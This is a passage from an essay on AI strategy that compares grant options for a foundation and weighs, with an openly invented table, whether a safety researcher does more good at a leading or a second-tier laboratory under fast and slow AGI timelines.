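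These grants would still be useful in the slow case, but the foundation could add others that would take years to produce results. It could train researchers, pay for studies of open-weight models, or help to start a laboratory that might matter in the 2030s. Helping to start a laboratory is the riskiest option, because a successful one could become another company for the leader to race against. The foundation would need a good reason to think the laboratory would stay unusually careful.

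#### A researcher choosing an employer

Suppose a safety researcher has offers from the leading laboratory, which has 200 safety researchers, and from a second-tier laboratory, which has 10. A crude way to compare the offers is to divide each laboratory's chance of being the first to build AGI by the size of its safety team. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Employer | Chance of building AGI first | Chance divided by team size |
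|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Leader | 60% | 0.3% |
| Fast | Second-tier laboratory | 1% | 0.1% |
| Slow | Leader | 20% | 0.1% |
| Slow | Second-tier laboratory | 5% | 0.5% |

The leader is the better choice in the fast case. The second-tier laboratory is better in the slow case, because today's ranking is a poor guide to who will build AGI and the researcher would have more influence in a small team. The calculation assumes that every member of a team matters equally and that only the winner's safety work counts. It also leaves out replaceability. If the leader could easily hire someone just as good, the second-tier laboratory would compare more favourably in both cases.

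Someone who works on making models more capable has more to worry about. In the fast case, helping the runner-up could bring it close enough that the leader skips tests, while helping the leader could bring AGI forward by weeks, which safety researchers need. In the slow case both effects matter less, because there is more time to correct mistakes.

A safety researcher who doesn't know which case is right has some reason to start at one of the leading companies. If AGI turns out to be decades away, the researcher can move to a smaller laboratory later and lose little. Someone who starts at the smaller laboratory and learns in the spring of 2027 that AGI is a few months away may not have time to change jobs and do anything useful.
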